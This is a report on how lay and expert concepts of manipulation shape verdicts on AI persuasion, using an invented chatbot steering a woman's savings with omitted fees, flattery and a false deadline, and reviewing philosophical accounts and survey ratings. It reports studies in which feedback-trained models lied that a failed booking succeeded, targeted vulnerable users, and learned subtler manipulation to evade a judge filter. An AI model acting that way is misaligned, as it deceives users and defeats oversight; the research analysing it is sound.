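# Lay and expert concepts of manipulation, and how they change verdicts on AI persuasion

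## What does a panel judge when it calls AI persuasion manipulative?

Manipulation is influence that people regard as illegitimate although it stops short of outright force. There is little agreement beyond that. Philosophers have defined it in terms of trickery, bypassed reasoning and pressure, and survey evidence suggests that people without philosophical training use the word somewhat differently again. The difference matters because AI systems now change people's minds in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that leading systems moved people's political attitudes 4.6 percentage points further in text chat than elite competitive debaters did. The AI's advantage over debaters who had since been coached disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length.

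One way to decide whether an AI changed someone's mind fairly is to give the transcript to a legitimacy panel, a group of people who took no part in the conversation and who judge whether the influence in it was acceptable. The members may be lay assessors, who have no professional training in the study of manipulation or persuasion, or expert assessors, who do. Their combined judgement on a conversation or a single message is called the verdict. If lay and expert assessors mean different things by "manipulation", a lay panel and an expert panel could reach opposite verdicts on the same transcript.

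### The savings transcript

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A woman asks a chatbot whether she should move her savings into a riskier investment fund. The company that runs the chatbot has set it to favour that fund, and nothing in the conversation tells her so. The chatbot makes four moves:

1. **The evidence.** It gives her accurate figures on the fund's past gains and leaves out its losses and fees.
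2. **The compliment.** It tells her that she has good judgement about money.
3. **The reminder.** It recalls that she said earlier that she wanted to be bolder.
4. **The deadline.** It tells her that the offer closes tonight, which is false.

She replies that this was helpful and that she will probably switch. The transcript ends there, before any money moves.

Two neighbouring cases are easier to classify. If the chatbot had set out the fund's gains, losses and fees, named its sources and left her to compare, that would have been rational persuasion, which is influence by honest reasons and evidence that the person can examine. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes rational persuasion as succeeding only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. If the chatbot had instead threatened to freeze her account unless she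 switched, that would have been coercion, which works by threats or by removing acceptable options. A coerced person usually knows what is happening but has no good way out.

Manipulation lies somewhere between these, as do most real exchanges, so panels have to judge them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence for exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, say that researchers dispute the distinction, and note that monitoring AI output for manipulation requires defining it first.

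### Why outsiders judge

The user is the natural person to ask whether the AI manipulated her, since she was there and it is her money, but her saying that the conversation helped is weak evidence either way. People tend to approve of influence that has worked on them, whether it was fair or not.

In one experiment, users' approval did little to distinguish manipulative chatbots from a neutral one. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people work through hypothetical financial or emotional decisions with one of three chatbots. One was neutral and served the participant's interests, another had a hidden aim of steering the participant towards a harmful option, and the third had the same hidden aim and a set of psychological tactics. In the financial scenarios, 97.5% of participants found the neutral chatbot helpful,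 compared with 86.8% for the plain manipulative one and 78.9% for the one with tactics. If an auditor thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be the neutral one or the plain manipulative one, a "helpful" rating at these rates lowers the probability of manipulation from 50% to about 47%.

Without prompting, 13.2% and 28.9% of participants in the two manipulative financial groups mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, while no one in the neutral group did. But each group had only about forty people and nobody's real savings were at stake, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

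Evidence from real use suggests the same, though less clearly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran an automated classifier over more than 500,000 conversations that users of the chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to distort the user's beliefs or take over the user's own value judgements and personal decisions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline, as did conversations in which users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. Approval fell well below the baseline when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often with expressions of regret. This contrast fits the idea that people rate influence lower only once they recognise it. It does not establish that idea, because each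 rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may simply like to defer.

Asking the user a more precise question doesn't fully solve this. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that people may be mistaken about what a system was doing to them, and that the question "did it try to change your behaviour?" can itself nudge them towards yes. Self-reports can therefore contain false positives as well as missed cases of manipulation.

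The way developers train these systems gives a further reason for outside judgement. Training on user feedback adjusts a model so that its replies earn more approval. Replies can earn more approval by meeting the user's standards better, or by changing those standards or the beliefs the user relies on to apply them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) analyses this formally by letting the function that represents a person's preferences change in response to what the system does. It concludes that common training practices most resemble objectives that actively reward such influence.

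In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book travel through a tool that returned an error. The users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another setting, which resembled therapy, only 2% of users would reward encouragement of harmful habits. The model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and encouraged them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. An average approval score would not reveal this. Because the users were simulated and the settings were designed to bring the problem out, the study shows that training on user feedback can produce such behaviour, but not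 how common it is.

A milder case occurred in a deployed product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, combined with other changes, may have contributed to the sycophancy.

A panel escapes these problems because its members were not the target of the influence and the system gained nothing, in that conversation, from pleasing them. They can also see information the user lacked, such as the company's instructions to the chatbot or the real closing date of the offer. But an assessor who knows nothing about fund fees will miss the omission in the savings transcript, just as the woman did, and a stranger can't easily tell whether she really wants to be bolder or only said so in passing.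 And if developers train a system on the panel's verdicts, training rewards the system for pleasing the panel. Williams and colleagues tried a version of this, using an LLM judge (a language model that labels conversations in place of human assessors) to filter bad conversations out of the training data. The filter helped in some settings, but in others the model being trained learned subtler manipulation.

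### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Panels also need to know which kind of harm they are looking for. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm occurs when the influence bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits a weakness in it, and so damages their ability to decide for themselves. Outcome harm is any damage that results from the belief or action the influence produces. On their account, manipulation always involves process harm, even when the attempt fails, and may also lead to outcome harm. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. For example, someone persuaded by excellent reasons to adopt a healthier diet might develop an eating disorder.

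Popular explanations tend not to separate the process of persuasion from its outcome. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a post for the AI company Google DeepMind, contrasts a model that gives someone facts for a healthcare decision that improves her well-being with one that uses fear to push her into a decision that damages her health. Process and outcome are both good in the first case and both bad in the second, so a reader can classify the cases correctly without learning which of the two the classification depends on.

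The savings transcript shows how judging the process differs from judging the outcome. If the woman switches, the fund might gain 40% over three years or lose 40%. The chatbot's words, and any effect they had on her reasoning that evening, are the same either way. A panel that judges process should therefore reach the same verdict in both cases, while one that judges outcome can't reach a verdict until the three years are up, unless it judges by the risk she took.

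Whether a panel should assess process or outcome depends on what the verdict is for. Akbulut and colleagues, who measured process harm by counting manipulative tactics in transcripts, note that Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A panel advising on a breach of that article would therefore have to assess actual or likely harm as well as the transcript. A developer testing a model before release has only the model's replies to assess, because they have not yet had consequences. El-Sayed and colleagues also favour attention to process because outcomes vary so much from person to person. For example, a chatbot that persuades people to count calories helps one user reach a healthy weight and harms another who is already underweight.

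El-Sayed and colleagues, following the philosopher Robert Noggle, treat manipulation as a wrong that other considerations can sometimes outweigh. An assessor can therefore find process harm in a conversation, call it manipulative, and still judge without contradiction that the manipulation was justified in the circumstances.

### Three parts of a verdict

Suppose two panels are told to judge only the process in the savings transcript, and they still disagree. Each panel's verdict depends on what its assessors noticed in the conversation, what criteria they used to decide whether something counted towards manipulation, and how much of it they required before calling the conversation manipulative. Panels can differ on any one of these while agreeing on the other two.

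Two panels with the same concept of manipulation can reach different verdicts if only one can tell that a statement is false. For example, both might hold that only false statements make a conversation manipulative, and that one is enough. They then judge a conversation in which the AI invents a deadline for an offer. The company has given one panel the terms of the offer, so its members see that the deadline is invented. The other panel has only the transcript, in which a false deadline looks exactly like a true one, so it reaches a different verdict.

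Giving both panels the terms of the offer removes that difference, but they can still disagree about which moves are objectionable, and more information would not settle that. Suppose both panels now notice all four moves, and both call a conversation manipulative if they object to at least two. One panel objects to any move that influences the woman other than by giving her a reason relevant to the fund. It objects to the compliment, the reminder and the deadline, so it calls the conversation manipulative. The other panel still objects only to false statements and finds just one, so it does not call the conversation manipulative.

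Lists of tactics can obscure the step from naming a tactic to objecting to it. El-Sayed and colleagues' catalogue of persuasive mechanisms includes flattery, cherry-picking and the use of what a user said earlier, and Sabour and colleagues recorded urgency as a tactic. An assessor with these lists could name every move in the transcript without showing that any of them was objectionable. El-Sayed and colleagues themselves see little inherent process harm in personalisation, and think that fitting honest arguments to a person's circumstances can be part of persuading her rationally. To object to a move, an assessor needs a criterion. Carroll and colleagues sort the candidates under four headings: whether the system had an incentive to influence the person, whether it acted with something like intent, how far the person was unaware of the influence, and whether the influence harmed her. Some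 of these lie partly outside the transcript, since a reader could not discover from the chatbot's replies alone that the company had set it to favour the fund.

Panels can also differ in how much objectionable content they require before calling a whole conversation manipulative. Suppose two panels agree that a false deadline is the only objectionable thing in a conversation. One might call the whole conversation manipulative because of it, while the other reserves the word for conversations that persuade mainly through deception and would describe this one as mostly fair with one lie in it. A panel's voting rule adds another threshold to those of its members. If five of nine assessors say "manipulative", that is the panel's verdict under a simple majority rule but not under a two-thirds rule.

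Agreement between panels can mislead in the same way, because they may reach the same verdict using different concepts of manipulation. Suppose one panel objects to any false statement, and another objects to any two moves that bypass reasons. Both call the savings transcript manipulative. If the deadline were removed, the first panel would no longer object, because the deadline is the only false statement. The second still would, because the compliment and the reminder both bypass reasons.

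The share of conversations a panel flags is therefore weak evidence of what its members mean by "manipulative". If experts flag 60% of a set and lay assessors flag 40%, the experts may have noticed more, objected to more kinds of behavior, or had a lower threshold for flagging. A researcher would need more than the labels to distinguish these explanations. Assessors could mark the passages that struck them, give a reason for each mark, and rate the severity of the whole conversation before labeling it.

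## How do philosophers and persuasion researchers define manipulation?

Experts disagree about what manipulation is, so an expert panel would not come to the savings transcript with a ready definition. Philosophers have published on the question since the 1970s without settling it, and persuasion researchers use the same words for different purposes. Part of the disagreement is about what a definition should do. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) asks whether theorists should follow the ordinary use of the word or give it a technical sense that suits their theory. Most philosophers stay fairly close to ordinary use and test their definitions against it. A definition looks too narrow if it excludes guilt trips, which people commonly call manipulative, and too broad if it includes dressing well for a job interview.

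### Bypassing or subverting reason

According to Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, the most popular account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. Influence bypasses reasoning when it works without engaging it. Subliminal advertising would clearly do this if it worked as people imagine, with a message too brief to notice sending someone out for a drink. Influence subverts reasoning when it makes a person think badly about a matter she does think through, as when a seller presents a correlation as proof of a cause.

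It is hard to say how strictly to interpret "bypassing". Few manipulators stop a person from reasoning altogether, and someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it. But if any influence that works partly by means other than reasons counts as manipulation, then smiling at a store clerk counts too. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), Noggle considers counting appeals to emotion as part of reasoning. A definition would then have to specify which emotional appeals are manipulative, which is close to the original question.

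The philosopher Moti Gorin devised a counterexample to the idea that manipulation must subvert reasoning. James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies, and Jacques believes that life would have no meaning without God. James gives him the best arguments against God's existence, hoping that Jacques will kill himself, and Jacques does. James seems to have manipulated Jacques, even though nothing interfered with Jacques's reasoning. Someone with an ulterior motive can apparently manipulate a person by giving him good reasons.

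Gorin therefore defined manipulation as deliberate, non-coercive influence that meets any one of four conditions:

- The influencer believes that the target lacks sufficient reason to do what he wants.
- He believes that she has sufficient reason, but that is not what motivates him.
- Her reason does motivate him, but he leads her to act for some other reason.
- He uses means that do not reliably track reasons, such as background music.

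Cohen replies with two versions of a story in which David truthfully tells Dina that a party will be full of useful contacts, while hoping that she will bring a friend he wants to date. Cohen sees no manipulation if Dina had asked for David's opinion, but does if David approached her knowing that she was interested in him. Gorin's conditions don't explain why it should matter who started the conversation, so anyone applying them already needs some sense of what manipulation is. Anyone assessing the savings transcript would face the same difficulty. The woman asked the chatbot for advice, as Dina asked David in the first version, and the chatbot also had a stake in the answer, though David's advice was at least honest.

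### Influence that the target cannot see

Other philosophers treat concealment as central to manipulation. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) call manipulation hidden influence, the covert subversion of another person's power to decide. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they say online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. On their account, the person being manipulated is unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it.

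This works well for influences that people rarely notice. A surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation can mention its 90% survival rate rather than its 10% death rate. The patient hears an accurate number but probably doesn't notice that the choice of number is steering her.

But a lot of manipulation happens in the open. In *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (2023), Cohen describes a mother who responds to a trivial decision of her daughter's by saying that she suffered too much in raising her to deserve this. The daughter sees what her mother is doing, and it works anyway. Nagging and peer pressure are usually just as visible.

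Philosophers who think manipulation must be covert have two replies. One is that the influencer's intention has to be hidden, even if the influence isn't. That covers an adviser who pretends to be neutral, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the influence nor the intention. The other reply, from the philosopher Radim Bělohrad, is that open influence is coercion if it is irresistible. Cohen objects that an unfaithful husband could then escape blame by showing that someone had openly seduced him. Philosophers have mostly argued from examples, and it would take surveys to find out whether ordinary people treat covertness as essential.

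Whether an AI system is judged manipulative can depend on what was hidden from the user. The woman could see everything the chatbot said to her, and only the company's instruction to favour the fund was hidden. An assessor looking for hidden words would find little, but one looking for hidden purposes could object to the whole conversation.

### Trickery and pressure

Noggle's own account, which he first published in 1996, extends the idea of deception beyond false beliefs. It holds that a manipulator tries to give someone any kind of faulty mental state: a false belief, an emotion that does not fit the situation, or attention to something that matters less than they think. The standard example is Iago, who feeds Othello's jealousy until Othello kills his wife. The account also separates good emotional appeals from bad ones by whether the emotion fits, so making someone feel guilty about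 a real wrong is not manipulation.

Philosophers disagree about whose standards determine what is faulty. Noggle's original version uses the influencer's own standards. This matches how we treat lying, since a person who sincerely passes on a falsehood is not a liar. Others use an objective standard, by which a salesman who honestly believes in a worthless fund might be a manipulator, though he would not be one by his own standards.

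Cohen argues that a person can be manipulated without making any mistake. In one of his cases, Gabby doesn't mind whether she gets option A or option D, and Daphne wants her to choose D. Daphne thinks asking directly is risky, so she gives Gabby sensible reasons to choose B, then to move from B to C, and then from C to D. Every step is reasonable and Gabby is content with the result, but she has been a pawn in Daphne's plan throughout. El-Sayed and colleagues similarly worry that long conversations with AI systems allow persuasion in steps too small to notice. An assessor who checked each reply separately for errors would miss this kind of manipulation.

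Cohen also gives a case of faulty belief without manipulation. A grumpy man who knows the way to the market tells a passer-by that he doesn't, because he can't face a conversation. He has lied, but Cohen does not think he has manipulated anyone, since he wanted nothing from the passer-by except to be left alone.

Defining manipulation as trickery also fits badly with nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, where the target may fully understand the situation. Pressure accounts start from these cases. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing on medical consent in 1986, describe a doctor who lets a patient know that she will be upset if he refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced, but he takes it to stay on good terms with her. He could have refused, so this isn't coercion, and his reasons for agreeing weren't medical, so it isn't rational persuasion either. Pressure accounts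 place manipulation between the two.

Pressure can't explain every case of manipulation, and most proponents of the pressure account don't claim that it does. Someone who lists the option he prefers first, because people tend to pick the first one, doesn't pressure anybody. The amount of pressure doesn't distinguish manipulation from coercion either. Cohen imagines a rich man who, for fun, offers a stranger a million dollars for his shoes, and a gang member who threatens to beat the stranger up for them. The offer may be much harder to refuse, but only the threat is coercion.

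Several philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, but this doesn't explain why the same word covers both. Noggle tries to explain it with his 2025 theory, the Mistake Account. He argues that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is a mistake just as a false belief is. Cohen objects with a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A couple are arguing about whether to go camping, and one of them asks the children, who are within earshot, who wants to go. The children cheer. The other parent decides, correctly, that going is now better than disappointing them. This looks like manipulation by pressure, but the parent who gave in made no mistake.

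### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, argues that philosophers have focused too much on manipulators' intentions and should look at what manipulators neglect. On his account, manipulation is negligent influence, in which the manipulator picks a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see her reasons.

He states this as two conditions, and an influencer who fails either one manipulates:

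1. The method he uses reveals reasons to the person.
2. If it had not revealed reasons, he would have chosen a different method.

A method reveals reasons if it makes the person more likely to do what her reasons support, because she recognises those reasons. Arguments can do this, but so can pictures and displays of emotion.

Klenk's best example is a politician who doesn't care about the environment but finds that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election. She passes the first condition because the arguments are sound and the voters reason properly, so they haven't fallen into any error. But she fails the second, because she would have used bad arguments just as readily if they had won more votes. Someone trying to influence others can pass without caring about their welfare. Klenk allows that a marketer can put up an accurate poster about a new medicine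 without manipulating anyone, even if he doesn't care what happens to the people who read it.

A case that Cohen raised against Gorin may be a counterexample to Klenk's account. Two people on a bad date fill the silence with abstract arguments that neither checks, and each goes home with a few badly founded beliefs. Both were careless about reasons, but neither manipulated the other. Klenk could answer that they weren't trying to influence each other. That answer would not cover a friend who tries to encourage someone with a pat on the shoulder, without thinking about whether it reveals a reason.

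Klenk accepts that his account covers a lot of harmless behaviour. Lovers and joking friends may manipulate each other, he says, and whether that is wrong depends on what the relationship calls for. A panel that adopted his account would therefore have to decide first whether the chatbot had been negligent about reasons, and then whether that negligence is unacceptable in a conversation about savings.

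### Doubts about defining it at all

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that one definition can cover every case, and he offers two quite different accounts while allowing that there are others. He also separates the question of whether an act is manipulative from whether it is wrong, since a doctor might manipulate a patient for good reasons. In a working definition that Cohen quotes, Sunstein calls influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation.

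One of the test cases in Sunstein's book suits this definition well. A hotel advertises rooms at $200 a night without mentioning another $90 in compulsory fees, so guests who reflect on the price are reflecting on the wrong number. The definition's weak point is the word "sufficiently". Cohen argues that what counts as sufficient depends on many conventions about sales, friendship, family life and so on, which no definition could spell out. Two assessors might accept Sunstein's wording and still disagree about how much reflection a financial chatbot should encourage in its users.

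Cohen concludes that manipulation is a cluster concept with no defining condition. A case counts as manipulation if it resembles the clearest examples in enough ways. The features he lists include getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency, unwanted effects on the target, and departure from what people expect in the situation. None of them is necessary, and most come in degrees. He thinks a metaphor unites the cluster: we call influence manipulative when it seems apt to say that one person is operating another like a machine.

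If Cohen is right, no sharp line separates manipulative conversations from the rest. A panel could still rank conversations from more to less manipulative, but someone would have to choose a cut-off to reach a yes-or-no verdict. Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad, because he counts as manipulation the small manoeuvres that smooth over social awkwardness. On his view, a chatbot that put a nervous user at ease might well be manipulating her, and the panel would have no reason to object.

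Other sceptics think people often don't need a definition. Barnhill suggests naming the specific feature that prompted an accusation of manipulation and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough to identify the forms governments should regulate. It may also be enough for a prohibition like the one in the EU's AI Act.

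### How persuasion researchers use the words

Most experimental persuasion researchers have not joined this search. Daniel O'Keefe, who wrote a standard textbook on persuasion, defines it as a successful intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication, where that person has some measure of freedom. The freedom condition rules out force but not manipulation, because someone who is being flattered or misled can usually still say no. The woman in the savings transcript could have closed the chat at any time, so if the chatbot changed her mind, the whole conversation counts as persuasion under O'Keefe's definition, including the false deadline.

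The psychologist Robert Cialdini is best known for six principles that explain why people comply with requests. People tend to return favours, to stay consistent with what they have already said or done, to follow what others do, to agree with people they like, to defer to authority, and to want what is scarce. He later added a seventh, unity, based on shared identity. Three of the chatbot's moves match his list closely. The compliment uses liking, the reminder uses consistency, and the deadline uses scarcity. Selective evidence is not one of his principles.

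This list, like other lists of tactics, doesn't separate acceptable uses of a tactic from unacceptable ones. For example, a deadline counts as a scarcity tactic whether it is real or false.

Persuasion researchers classify in this way because they want to measure the effects of techniques. An experimenter can write two versions of a request, one with a deadline and one without, and compare how many people agree to each. She needs a measurable effect and a description of the technique that another laboratory could follow, but she doesn't need to know whether the deadline was fair. Philosophers who define manipulation usually want to understand why people object to it morally, so they look for the feature that would explain what is wrong with it, even when they keep moral words out of the definition.

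El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" as an umbrella term for rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of both. They note that other writers use the word more widely, to include force and threats, or more narrowly, for rational persuasion alone. These differences can confuse a panel of assessors. If its form asks whether a conversation was "persuasion or manipulation", an assessor who follows El-Sayed and colleagues could reasonably tick both.

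They define AI output as manipulative if it (1) is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do, (2) does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and (3) does so in ways likely to damage people's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making. The second condition concerns techniques and the other two concern probable effects, as one would expect from persuasion research. The concern for autonomy comes from philosophy. To apply the third condition, an assessor has to judge whether a tactic would damage the particular person's decision or only influence it.

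### What becomes of intention

Many of these accounts assume that manipulators act intentionally. Gorin requires deliberate influence, Noggle requires an attempt to induce a faulty mental state, and El-Sayed and colleagues quote Susser and colleagues' description of manipulation as influencing someone "intentionally and covertly". It is unclear whether a chatbot has such intentions.

Requiring conscious intention may be too strict even for people. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only want to get his way and be reckless about how he does it, and that he may not realise this about himself. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem to be a way of making them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously plan this. If Joan manipulates her relatives, then manipulation does not require conscious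 intention, and an AI system's lack of it does not rule out manipulation.

Carroll and colleagues suggest a functional notion of intent that involves no claim about consciousness. In their sense, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. One sign of intent would be that the system adapts to changed circumstances in ways that maintain its influence on the person. An auditor could replay the savings conversation without the woman's remark about wanting to be bolder. If the chatbot found other ways to steer her to the same fund, across many variations of the conversation, that would be evidence of a plan. If it dropped the subject, the reminder might have been a stock phrase.

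This kind of test requires access to the system and many conversations, but a panel normally has only one transcript. Some of the stricter definitions that Carroll and colleagues review also require knowing what the system expects to happen and what it values, and that information is hard to get from a language model.

Another option is to look for the intention in the people behind the system. That is easy in the savings case, because the company set the chatbot to favour the fund. It is harder when training produces behaviour that nobody asked for, as when Williams and colleagues' model learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a looser version, in which a system is manipulative if its designers did not take enough care to prevent manipulative behaviour. That would cover the booking model, but the verdict would then depend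 on the designers' conduct, which the transcript doesn't show.

Some accounts of manipulation don't require intention. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition refers only to the output and its likely effects, so an assessor can apply it to text from any source. The trickery account with an objective standard would also apply without intention if one dropped the word "attempt" and asked whether the output tended to produce faulty mental states. An assessor can likewise judge covertness by what the user could see, and pressure by the consequences she would have faced for refusing.

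Klenk's account is a partial exception. It doesn't require an aim to mislead, but applying it does require knowing why the influencer chose one method over another. If a developer trains a system only to make sales, the system will learn whatever methods sell, whether or not they reveal reasons. That looks very much like negligence in Klenk's sense, but an assessor would have to know about the training to say so.

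### The four moves under each account

The table applies seven accounts of manipulation to the savings transcript. The sixth is Sunstein's working definition, and the seventh is El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulative output. The entries are this report's own applications of the definitions, and some of the philosophers might object to them. The entries assume that the assessors know about the company's setting and the false deadline. Cohen's cluster concept has no row because it does not determine whether a single move, taken alone, is manipulative.

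| Manipulation is... | Evidence without losses or fees | Compliment | Reminder | False deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or subverting reason | Yes, it skews her comparison | Yes, it is no reason to choose the fund | Only if it plays on a wish to seem consistent | Yes |
| Hidden influence | Yes, she can't see the omission | Only if she misses its purpose | Only if she misses its purpose | Yes |
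| Trickery | Yes | Only if it is insincere or makes her overconfident | Only if it gives boldness too much weight | Yes |
| Non-coercive pressure | No | No | Slightly, if backing down would embarrass her | Yes |
| Negligence about reasons | Yes | Yes | Probably, given the company's setting | Yes |
| Too little appeal to reflection | Partly | Partly | No, it invites her to think about her aims | Yes |
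| Exploiting biases or misrepresenting information | Yes | Only if it is likely to impair her decision | Only if it is likely to impair her decision | Yes |

The deadline is objectionable on all seven accounts, for different reasons. It gives the woman a false belief, conceals a fact from her, puts pressure on her and cuts her reflection short. Unlike the grumpy man's lie, it was also used to get someone to do something. A panel that required only one objectionable move would therefore call this conversation manipulative whichever account it used.

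The accounts give different verdicts if the chatbot never invents the deadline. An assessor who thinks of manipulation as pressure would find almost nothing to object to, while most of the others would still object that the chatbot left out the losses and fees. If the chatbot had included those too, only the compliment and the reminder would be left. An assessor looking for trickery would then find no manipulation, provided the compliment was sincere and the woman did want to be bolder. One who followed Klenk might still call the conversation manipulative, because a chatbot set to sell the fund would have said whatever sold it.

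Each of these assessors would be applying a definition that philosophers defend, and none would have misread the transcript. More training would not make them agree, since they already know the arguments. Whoever sets up an expert panel therefore has to tell its members which definition to apply. Otherwise, the verdict will depend on who is on the panel.

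## Which kinds of influence do ordinary people call manipulative?

Ordinary people rarely have a definition of manipulation in mind when they use the word. The criteria they apply make up a folk concept, whether or not they could state them. Some researchers have studied this concept by asking people to rate a list of techniques, and others by asking people for their own examples. The evidence from both methods is thin, because there is only one detailed rating study, from one country, and the surveys of people's own examples asked only about influence outside awareness.

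### Forty techniques on one scale

Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, first collected the techniques that people use to influence each other in conversation. They screened more than 2,000 academic records and drew 42 techniques from 34 articles on settings such as negotiations, family life and online grooming. They dropped two techniques that confused some people in a small pilot, leaving 40.

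They then recruited 182 people in the UK and excluded 18 who gave every item the same score. The remaining 164 imagined someone trying to talk them into something they might be reluctant to do and that would benefit the persuader. The instructions gave examples: handing over money, working for free, and stealing from an employer.

Participants rated each technique from 1 to 7 on five scales. The main one, the influence scale, ran from persuasion at 1 through manipulation at 4 to coercion at 7. The others measured how harmful the technique was (in its process, not its outcome), how well it would work on the participant, how much choice it would leave, and how easily the participant could detect the speaker's intentions. Muir and colleagues reversed the last two, so a high score means little choice or intentions that are hard to detect.

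The table gives the average ratings for twelve of the techniques.

| Technique | Influence | Harm | Covertness | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasons | 1.92 | 2.27 | 3.54 | Persuasion |
| Information or evidence | 2.24 | 2.36 | 3.58 | Persuasion |
| Humour | 2.81 | 2.22 | 4.75 | Persuasion |
| Friendliness and help | 2.96 | 2.11 | 5.06 | Persuasion |
| Reminder of scarcity | 3.29 | 2.82 | 3.19 | Persuasion |
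| Emotional plea | 3.63 | 3.58 | 3.46 | Neither |
| Flattery | 3.64 | 2.39 | 4.13 | Persuasion |
| Reminder of commitments | 4.06 | 3.44 | 2.99 | Manipulative-coercive |
| Persistence | 4.17 | 4.02 | 2.34 | Manipulative-coercive |
| Guilt | 4.49 | 4.56 | 3.13 | Manipulative-coercive |
| Contractual terms | 5.04 | 4.42 | 2.98 | Manipulative-coercive |
| Threats | 6.60 | 6.17 | 1.71 | Manipulative-coercive |

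The last column comes from a cluster analysis, a statistical method that sorts ratings into groups with similar profiles. Muir and colleagues ran it on influence, harm and covertness. They left out effectiveness and choice, which did little to separate the groups. Two groups fitted the data best. In the one they named "Persuasion", influence averaged 2.71, harm was low and intentions were fairly well hidden. In the one they named "Manipulative-Coercion", influence averaged 5.01, harm was high and intentions were obvious. They assigned techniques to the group that held most of their ratings, which put 18 in the persuasion group and 12 in the manipulative-coercive group. The other 10, including emotional pleas and promises of reward, had ratings split too evenly to be assigned to either.

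A rating in the manipulative-coercive group doesn't mean that the participant called the technique manipulative. For example, 57 of the 159 ratings of logical reasons fell into that group, although logical reasons had the lowest average of all 40 techniques on the influence scale. The grouping depended on harm and obviousness as well as on the influence scale.

Correlations run from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean that two ratings are barely related. Muir and colleagues also report that influence correlated with harm at .42, while its correlation with covertness was −.05, which was not statistically significant.

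### Does hidden influence count as manipulation?

Participants in a study by Muir and colleagues rated intentions as hardest to detect behind friendliness, humour and personal disclosure, all of which fell into the persuasion group, and easiest to detect behind threats. Muir and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that people would find manipulative and coercive techniques the most hidden and persuasive ones the most open.

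This suggests that hiding an intention isn't enough to make influence manipulative. If it were, friendliness should have scored higher than guilt on the influence scale, but it scored much lower. Most philosophers who stress covertness don't claim that it is enough. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, for instance, also requires the manipulator to exploit a weakness in how the target makes decisions, and a friendly manner can conceal a purpose without exploiting any such weakness.

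These philosophers hold that manipulation has to be hidden, so a better counterexample would be a technique that people find both open and manipulative. Guilt comes closest. It averaged 4.49 on the influence scale, and participants agreed about it more than about any other technique except threats. They also thought the speaker's intentions would be more obvious than hidden, as in the case of the mother whose daughter clearly sees what she is doing. Participants rated persistence as even more obvious, and it averaged 4.17, but they disagreed widely about it, so its average is weaker evidence.

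Friendliness averaged 2.96 on a scale where 1 meant persuasion and 4 meant manipulation, so its average was closer to manipulation. Some participants may have called it persuasion and others manipulation, or most may have placed it in between. It is also too strong, then, to say that participants found friendliness and humour "not manipulative".

Muir and colleagues calculated the correlation of −.05 across the 164 participants, so it shows only that people who placed techniques nearer to coercion overall did not tend to find them more hidden overall. The argument about covertness depends on whether people find the more hidden techniques more manipulative, which this correlation doesn't measure.

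In the published averages for the 40 techniques, influence correlates with harm at .94 and with covertness at −.62. Much of the negative correlation comes from threats, intimidation and forcefulness, which are obvious and lie at the coercive end. Nobody who defines manipulation by covertness expects coercion to be hidden, so the negative correlation is weaker evidence against that definition than it first appears.

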